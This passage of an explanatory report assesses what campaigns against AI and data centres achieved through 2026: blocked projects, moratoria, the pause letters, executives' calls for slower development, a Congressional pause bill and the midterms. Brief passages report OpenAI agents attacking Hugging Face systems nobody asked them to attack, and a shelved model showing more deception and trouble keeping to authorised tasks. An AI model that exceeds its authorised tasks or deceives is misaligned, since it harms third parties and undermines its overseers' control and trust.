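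A second study of the atlas covers only energy projects. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper, Avila and colleagues, 2020) mapped 649 cases of resistance to fossil fuel and low-carbon projects, and found that over a quarter of the projects had been suspended or delayed. This rate is higher partly because it includes delays, which are easier to win than cancellations. Low-carbon projects, many of them hydroelectric dams, provoked as much conflict as fossil fuel projects, so people who support a technology in general may still oppose it near their homes.

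Both studies, like NAVCO, miss conflicts that nobody recorded. Scheidel and colleagues call the atlas a convenience sample from an unknown total number of conflicts, and warn that it is not globally representative. The missing cases probably include many defeats, but also projects that developers quietly dropped after one angry meeting, so the size of the bias is unknown.

### How many data centres have opponents stopped?

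Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks opposition to data centres in the United States. According to Exponent's (2025) summary of its first report, residents and activists blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion. Later totals were much larger. The table draws on Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*, and on other figures from the group that appeared in Fortune and in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

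| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | $130 billion | 833, in 49 states |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843, in 49 states |

The number of groups doubled in early 2026 and then almost stopped growing, perhaps because most places with a proposed data centre already had a group. Some campaigns are far larger than anything AI pause groups have organised. TechSpot reported that more than 500,000 people signed a petition against one project in Tennessee. However, signing takes seconds, and many of the signers may live elsewhere.

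The dollar values need careful reading because a few huge projects dominate them. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* attributed $98 billion to a single quarter, well over half of that year's total. A project that stalls in two successive quarters may also count in both. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports to people interested in political risk, so it has a commercial reason to take that risk seriously. Much of the announced cost of an AI data centre is for chips, which a company can install somewhere else.

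The main problem is that the totals combine projects that were stopped with projects that were only delayed. The first report separates the two, and only 28% of the value was blocked. Counts of cancellations alone are lower than the table suggests. Heatmap Pro, a research service that sells data on local opposition, counted at least 25 cancelled projects in 2025, out of nearly 100 that faced some opposition, according to Heatmap News' *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. There were six cancellations in 2024. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reported another record in the first quarter of 2026, with more than 20 cancellations.

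The latest figures come from a different tracker, Relae, which counted 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that community opposition stopped between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae and Heatmap Pro may define a cancellation differently, so the fall from more than 20 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition weakened over the summer.

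About one in four contested data centres ended in cancellation in 2025, more than double the overall cancellation rate in the Environmental Justice Atlas. The comparison is rough, but the gap is plausible. Opponents usually hear about a data centre while it still needs permission, whereas the atlas includes many mines and dams that were already operating. Local councillors also often make the decision, and they depend on the votes of people who would live beside the data centre.

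No tracker's published total separates projects that moved from projects that were cancelled. If a company drops one site and builds the same computers 50 miles away, the total still includes the dropped site as a defeat for the company. That is accurate for the neighbours, but it is no gain for people who want less AI, because the amount of computing hasn't changed.

### How do residents get a project withdrawn?

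Google's plan for Franklin Township, on the south-eastern edge of Indianapolis, is a typical case. Google wanted to build a data centre campus on about 468 acres that first had to be rezoned. A city commission approved the change, but the elected City-County Council had the final decision. Residents put up yard signs, circulated petitions and packed public meetings, objecting to the amount of water and electricity the campus would use. By the night of 22 September 2025, when the council was due to vote, it looked likely to reject the plan. Google's lawyer told the council that the company was withdrawing its application.

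The residents could succeed without changing Google's mind about data centres, by persuading a majority of one council to vote, on a fixed date, against an approval that Google needed to build. AI pause groups have no such vote to influence, because no government has to approve a training run. Google also lost little by withdrawing, because it had not started building and could still apply elsewhere.

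Objections of this kind are about the data centre itself and what it costs the neighbours. In Wake County, North Carolina, where a developer also withdrew a planned campus, a resident complained that the bill for new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility", Fortune (2026) reported. Supporters of both parties make such complaints. According to Gizmodo, most of the projects cancelled in 2025 were in Republican states such as Kentucky and Indiana, in counties that had voted for President Trump.

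Local refusal does not always stop a data centre. Fortune reported in May 2026 that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have also started to fight back, with some success. A company with billions of dollars at stake can afford years of lawyers' fees that a small town usually can't.

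### What have moratoria and ballots added?

A data centre moratorium is a temporary halt to permits for new data centres. It does not restrict AI training, so it is not an AI pause, although the two are easy to confuse in a headline.

New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, while officials write new rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). In May, developers were asking to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for about a million American homes. The order has large gaps. It does not cover local permits or projects whose permit applications were already complete,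 and it exempts some research facilities, including a state-backed AI consortium, according to MeriTalk SLG.

Maine had come within one House vote of acting first, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections and an audit of projects. The order matters because Texas is one of the places a company refused elsewhere would be likely to go.

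Counties and towns have begun to act before anyone applies to build a data centre. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several examples. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, stopped new construction for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, did so through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Early mobilisation of this kind was associated with success in the Environmental Justice Atlas, and neighbouring towns that act together make it harder for a developer to move a project a short distance. But a ban changes nothing in a county where developers never planned to build, so the number of moratoria is a poor measure of their effect.

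Voters have been even more hostile to data centres than councils have. On 3 November 2026, they favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures against them and rejecting 13 in favour (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

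| What the 40 results did | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Added conditions, such as zoning rules or a public vote on each project | 5 |
| Refused rezoning, permission or negotiating terms that a project needed | 6 |
| Expressed an opinion with no legal force | 9 |

About three quarters of these results are legally binding, unlike most of the local votes for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. They are still a poor guide to how the whole country would vote, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

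Polls avoid that problem and support the same conclusion. About 70% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data centre in their area, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. The figure in TechRadar's headline is 59%. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction. The Ohio result is the most useful to a campaign because it concerns the whole state, not just the respondent's neighbourhood.

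### Do these wins slow AI?

Whether local fights succeed depends first on what the blocked projects are compared with. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used about 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo. The table compares this figure with several measures of data centre construction.

| Compared with | Size | 4.7 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that opened in 2025 | nearly 6 GW | about 80% |
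| Capacity that developers planned to open in 2026 | 16 GW | 29% |
| US projects in active development | about 80 GW | 6% |
| Forecast US demand from data centres in 2035 | 106 GW | 4% |
| All proposed US projects | 241 GW | 2% |

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported the first two sizes, which come from the research firm Sightline Climate. CIO Dive reported the total of 241 gigawatts, a third of it in active development, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The 2035 forecast comes from Gizmodo.

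None of these comparisons is ideal. Comparing the cancelled projects with one year's openings overstates the loss, because they would have opened over several years. The 241 gigawatts include many proposals that will never be built, partly because developers often apply in several places for one data centre, so a comparison with that total understates the loss. The fairest comparison is probably with projects in active development, where the loss is about 6%. Forecasts also differ widely. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) forecasts that data centres will need 167 gigawatts by 2030, while Gizmodo gives 106 gigawatts for 2035.

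Cancellations have also risen since 2025, and other projects face delays. Sightline expected 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to open late or not at all, mostly late. It cited power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition, but nobody has worked out how much of the delay each causes.

Even a large number of blocked sites may not reduce the total amount of computing. A working data centre needs chips, electricity and a permitted site, and whichever is scarcest sets the limit:

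capacity built = the smallest of (capacity with chips, capacity with electricity, capacity with permitted sites)

Local protests reduce the total data centre capacity built only once permitted sites are scarcer than both chips and electricity. Suppose that in one year the industry has enough chips for 10 gigawatts, enough electricity for 12 and enough permitted sites for 15. If protesters block 4 gigawatts of sites, 11 remain and companies still build 10. If they block 7, only 8 remain, so companies build 2 gigawatts less, and each further gigawatt blocked reduces the total by another gigawatt.

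Sites were probably not the scarcest resource for data centres in 2026. Fortune reported that the credit rating agency Moody's considered chips a tighter limit than local opposition, and put blocked projects at 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending. Wood Mackenzie found that developers had turned from new proposals to existing ones because of queues for grid connections. In those conditions, a company that loses a site can send its chips to another one, and a rival may take the company's place in the grid queue.

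Local fights seem mainly to move data centres elsewhere. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* describes local politics as shaping where companies can build, rather than whether they build. Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't require quick replies to users, so it can be done far from any city. Companies can also build abroad, although TechSpot reports similar opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

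People who see the fights as leverage over AI can reasonably reply that the three limits are linked. A site is useful only if it has electricity, and few good sites have a grid connection, so blocking one of those does more damage than blocking a site without one. Companies that generate their own electricity to avoid the queue often need gas turbines, which annoy the neighbours further, so opposition to buildings can tighten the limit on electricity too. A year's delay is also expensive when chips lose value quickly and a competitor may release a better model.

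Statewide rules make this argument stronger. A company can avoid one hostile county, but if New York, Texas and a dozen other states refused permits or grid connections in the same year, sites could become the scarcest input. Such rules would also bind every company at once. The moratoria so far are too short and have too many exemptions to have these effects, and most states have no moratorium.

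Having fewer data centres would not necessarily make AI less dangerous. Companies use much of their computing power to answer customers' requests, so a company that ran short could raise prices or ration its free service to keep its largest training runs going. Local fights might then make AI scarcer for the public well before they delayed the next model, which limits what a pause group could gain by allying with data centre opponents.

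## What have campaigns against AI achieved so far?

Campaigns have won limits on particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police, though governments and companies have since undone several of those limits. The pause movement has not brought about a pause in AI development. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies called for slower development, and a bill to pause development reached Congress. Security incidents and warnings from the companies' own staff explain the timing of both better than protest does.

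Three questions help to separate a campaign's wins from coincidences:

- Did the campaign come before the decision?
- Do the people who made the decision say that the campaign influenced them?
- Would other causes have been enough without it?

The order of events is the easiest evidence to check, and it can rule out a claim that a campaign caused an outcome but can't confirm one. Decision-makers' statements are more convincing when they embarrass the speaker, as when an executive admits giving in to pressure. Most disputes are about whether other causes would have been enough to produce the outcome without the campaign.

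### Did Google's staff end its work on Project Maven?

In 2017 Google began supplying software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Employees objected in April 2018, writing that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract expire in 2019. Gizmodo reported that she also told them the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

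Google's withdrawal from the contract is the strongest success any campaign against AI can claim. The protest came before the withdrawal, the executive in charge blamed the backlash, and Google had a commercial reason to stay because its managers hoped the small contract would lead to much larger ones. The staff won by petitioning and resigning, though some accounts credit walkouts. Google's mass walkout came that November and was about sexual harassment.

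The campaign against Project Maven led Google to leave the project, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, cited global competition over AI.

Google's employees had less power by then. The company cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, which made the remaining staff easier to replace. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Google had made a pledge under pressure from its employees and abandoned it less than seven years later, after that pressure weakened. A company could abandon a voluntary promise to pause in the same way.

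### Did bans on facial recognition last?

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to stop the police and other city departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance followed a model law that the American Civil Liberties Union had promoted for years, so its text shows the campaign's influence. Reuters later counted about two dozen American state and local governments that restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021.

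Other causes also helped the bans pass. San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, so the ban had little effect on them. Researchers had also shown that several commercial systems made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on white men, and the police murder of George Floyd in 2020 made later bans easier to pass. These causes explain why councils were willing to act, but not why so many chose a ban rather than asking for better software.

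Several governments later loosened their restrictions on facial recognition or let them expire. Virginia restricted police use in 2021 and loosened the rules in 2022. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but let police use it again in 2022, when violent crime was high. California's three-year ban on using it with police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. San Francisco kept its ban, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

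The bans were easy to pass and easy to repeal because either step took only one vote of a council or legislature. An international treaty would be much harder to win and probably harder to abandon.

### Who cancelled 61 government algorithms?

*Automating Public Services* (Joanna Redden and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 61 automated systems that government agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Agencies used such systems to look for welfare fraud, assess families or predict crime. Most cancellations had more than one cause. Some agencies found that a system did not work well, some lost or feared a lawsuit, and some faced criticism from journalists and civil society groups.

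Campaigners deserve most credit where they went to court, because there would have been no ruling without their lawsuit. In the Netherlands, civil liberties groups sued over SyRI, a system that combined personal records to flag people as possible welfare cheats. In February 2020 a court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated human rights, and the government stopped using the system. Campaigners deserve less credit where an agency gave up a system because of too many errors, since the agency might well have done so without any protests.

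Street protest had a clearer role in the withdrawal of England's exam results in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled the exams, and an algorithm lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had recommended. Students demonstrated, and the government withdrew the results four days after issuing them. But ministers might have given way without any demonstrations. Scotland had already reversed a similar decision, many of the government's own MPs were angry, and the students had several hundred thousand families on their side and a named person to blame.

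The catalogue lists only successes, so it can't show how often critics fail. All these victories concern how an organisation used AI, and none limited how powerful a system a company could train.

### What did the 2023 pause letter achieve?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

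No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present the delay as a response to the letter, which he criticized for lacking technical nuance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

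Supporters argue that the letter nonetheless changed the debate. Their best evidence is that in April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own letter, in which they cited the original and called for a world summit on AI. The original letter therefore probably had some influence on them. Britain held a summit that November.

The letter's effect on public opinion is harder to determine. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023. That period included the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter, as well as a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to speak freely. ChatGPT alone might have caused most of the rise, since it gave millions of people their first direct experience of the technology. By 2025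 the figure was 50%, no higher than in 2023 despite two years of growth in the pause movement.

Critics argue the opposite, that the letter intensified the race it was meant to stop. Timnit Gebru and other researchers objected that it exaggerated what AI could do, and such exaggeration can attract investors. Musk founded an AI company the same month he signed the letter.

The order of events counts against this claim. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI, and in February, Google announced its rival to ChatGPT. Musk registered his company about two weeks before the letter appeared. The letter may have added to the excitement, but the race had already begun, and the companies had products and customers to publicize it.

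### What about the 2025 statement and ControlAI?

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a shorter demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The more than 100,000 signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, so support extended well beyond the people who usually worry about AI. No government adopted the ban, and no leading company agreed to it.

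The statement may have mattered more as a template for legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill eleven months later that would also ban superintelligence. This is only weak evidence that the statement influenced the bill, because other groups, including ControlAI, had asked for much the same thing.

About 100 parliamentarians back ControlAI's statement, and this result is easy to attribute to its campaign because they would not have signed the statement without being shown it. But that is equivalent to about 7% of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses of Parliament, and the share is lower if signatories from the devolved legislatures are excluded.

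Signing was also easy for MPs in the governing Labour party, whose 2024 election manifesto had already promised "binding regulation" of the companies that build the most powerful models. Those who signed were asking the government to keep that promise. The signatures have not led to a law so far, but ControlAI will know which MPs to contact if the government introduces a bill.

### Why did AI company leaders call for a slower pace?

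The table gives the order of the main events in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar call for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12 September | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse slower development |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
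| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable holds its "Freeze AI Now" walkout |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |

The four executives made their statements within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis called the essay's direction correct that evening. Musk had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

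Stop the AI Race had already asked all four men to promise to halt if every rival did too, and none of them has made that promise. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One part of his plan resembles the group's call for independent auditors. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do so too.

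The companies have begun to carry out that part. Anthropic announced in October that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had such access. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. Neither company has announced a limit on how fast it will improve its models.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which is a protest. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

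Executives have little to gain by admitting that protesters changed their minds, so their silence about protesters proves little, and the events of that week are better evidence. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) traces the executives' consensus to the aftermath of Coxon's resignation. The day after Coxon's warning appeared, Senator Chris Murphy urged people to read it, in a message that Irreplaceable later used to advertise its walkout. Janssen's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (2026) reported that politicians of several kinds wanted immediate action by 11 September. The walkout can't have caused the executives' statements, because it drew on them and came more than five weeks later.

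The companies may also have acted out of self-interest. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose, and gives Sanders's proposed ban as the more extreme alternative. If so, campaigners who made a ban seem possible may have helped push the companies towards a milder plan. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors.

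OpenAI had also begun moving toward support for mandatory national safety requirements before Coxon's resignation could have had much effect. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI published a long argument for such requirements days before Amodei's essay. A large company would have needed more than a few days to settle on that position.

PauseAI had been making its demand since 2023, and for three years the executives did not act on it. In the summer of 2026, AI progress sped up and the incidents became more serious. Because the campaign had been there all along, it cannot by itself explain a sudden change. It may still have been necessary, but the events of one September are not enough to test that.

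### Did protest stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

Campaigners had already been calling for this kind of restraint, but OpenAI mentioned only its tests in its explanation. The tests alone would probably have been enough, because after the Hugging Face incident, a second episode in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions could have driven away customers and invited regulation. Public pressure may have made the standards stricter, though there is no direct evidence of that.

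OpenAI also cancelled a release rather than a line of research, and it brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is encouraging for people who want a pause mainly because it shows that a leading company can withhold a finished model and stay in business.

### Did campaigners put a pause bill before Congress?

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced comes closer to the pause movement's demands than anything else before Congress. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

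Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, as Walker (2026) reported at the time in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Coxon's resignation and the executives' statements came later, so neither can have prompted it. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, link the plan to a series of cyberattacks that used AI. Sanders himself spoke of frightening new stories "nearly every day" about companies losing control of their technology.

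Incidents explain why Sanders acted when he did, but not why he chose a pause. After a cyberattack, a legislator could as easily propose stronger security rules or higher fines. Campaigners had spent three years arguing for a pause and a ban, and the bill contains both, so they more plausibly influenced its content than its timing. Sanders was also in touch with campaigners. He spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

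The bill's supporters included a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Employee pressure succeeded at Google in 2018, but these employees were backing a law and had not refused to work.

The bill had little chance of passing. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

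### Did AI decide the midterm elections?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda in January. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. This list of issues includes neither human extinction nor a pause on AI.

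In a poll by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). These results can both be right, because a voter may call half a dozen issues major factors while naming the cost of living as the one that decided the vote. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

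Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, similarly concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. By contrast, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Democratic candidates thought the subject would help them. They ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for federal office and state governor, according to an analysis quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*.

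Some of the evidence for a large effect is weaker than it looks. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records that favoured the AI industry. To show that those records caused their defeats, it would need to compare the losers with Republicans in similar districts who won. Republicans in Congress on average favoured data centres, so most Republican losers would have had such records even if no voter cared about the issue.

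Organised groups took part most directly by spending on campaigns. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, put $72.3 million into races over AI, by Gage's count.

| Groups | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the AI industry, led by Leading the Future | $27.9 million | Lost all three competitive general-election races it picked |
| In favour of stricter rules | $44.4 million | Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost; all 10 candidates that two populist groups opposed were defeated |

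The Democratic wave explains most of the impressive results in the last row. Public First, a network to which Anthropic has given $40 million, supported candidates of both parties. If its money had decided these races, the Republicans it backed should have done about as well as the Democrats. Most of the 10 defeated candidates were also Republicans. The wave can't explain why Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost, but one race is not enough to show that the money worked.

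The industry's spending was no more effective. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that the super PACs of the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million, and that most of what they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less as a result. That would help campaigners even if their own money changed no votes.

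Street protesters had very little to do with any of this. PauseAI stays out of party politics, and Irreplaceable does not plan to press candidates until 2028. Candidates met opposition to AI more from unions, parents and people living near planned data centres. In a discussion reported by Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one particular thing.

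### Has any government adopted a pause?

By early December 2026, no government had adopted a pause on training more powerful AI systems, and no treaty required one. New York's moratorium covered only data centres, and the summer's export controls interrupted only the use of two finished models.

Lawmakers have passed milder rules. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and groups such as Encode lobbied for it. Cappelletti reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both laws allow AI development to continue.

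| Outcome | Change by December 2026 | Likeliest main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Large increase | Incidents, warnings from insiders |
| Public opinion | More concern since 2022, and wide support for regulation | ChatGPT, fears about jobs and bills |
| Company decisions | Outside evaluators, one cancelled release | Incidents, internal tests, fear of regulation |
| Elections | AI became an issue but decided few races | Cost of living, data centres |
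| Law | Rules on transparency and oversight | Lobbying, incidents |
| Treaty | None | |
| Actual slowdown | None visible | |

The last row matters most to people who want a pause. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year. Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate doesn't show that he broke his word. But it does mean a company could slow down considerably and still be moving faster than in 2025.

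The next change is most likely to come through law. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has already proposed the FRONTIER Act with a Republican. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Requiring approval would resemble part of PauseAI's proposal, but it would not amount to a pause if the government intended to approve most models.

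Trump would still have to sign it. By WilmerHale's count, with a few races undecided, the Democrats had won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate:

290 − 256 = 34 Republicans in the House

67 − 55 = 12 Republicans in the Senate

Democrats would also have to agree among themselves, and Irwin and colleagues expect them to disagree about what to do. A bill requiring safety tests might get the Republican votes it needs, but supporters of a pause would have to win those votes while Chinese companies kept developing AI.
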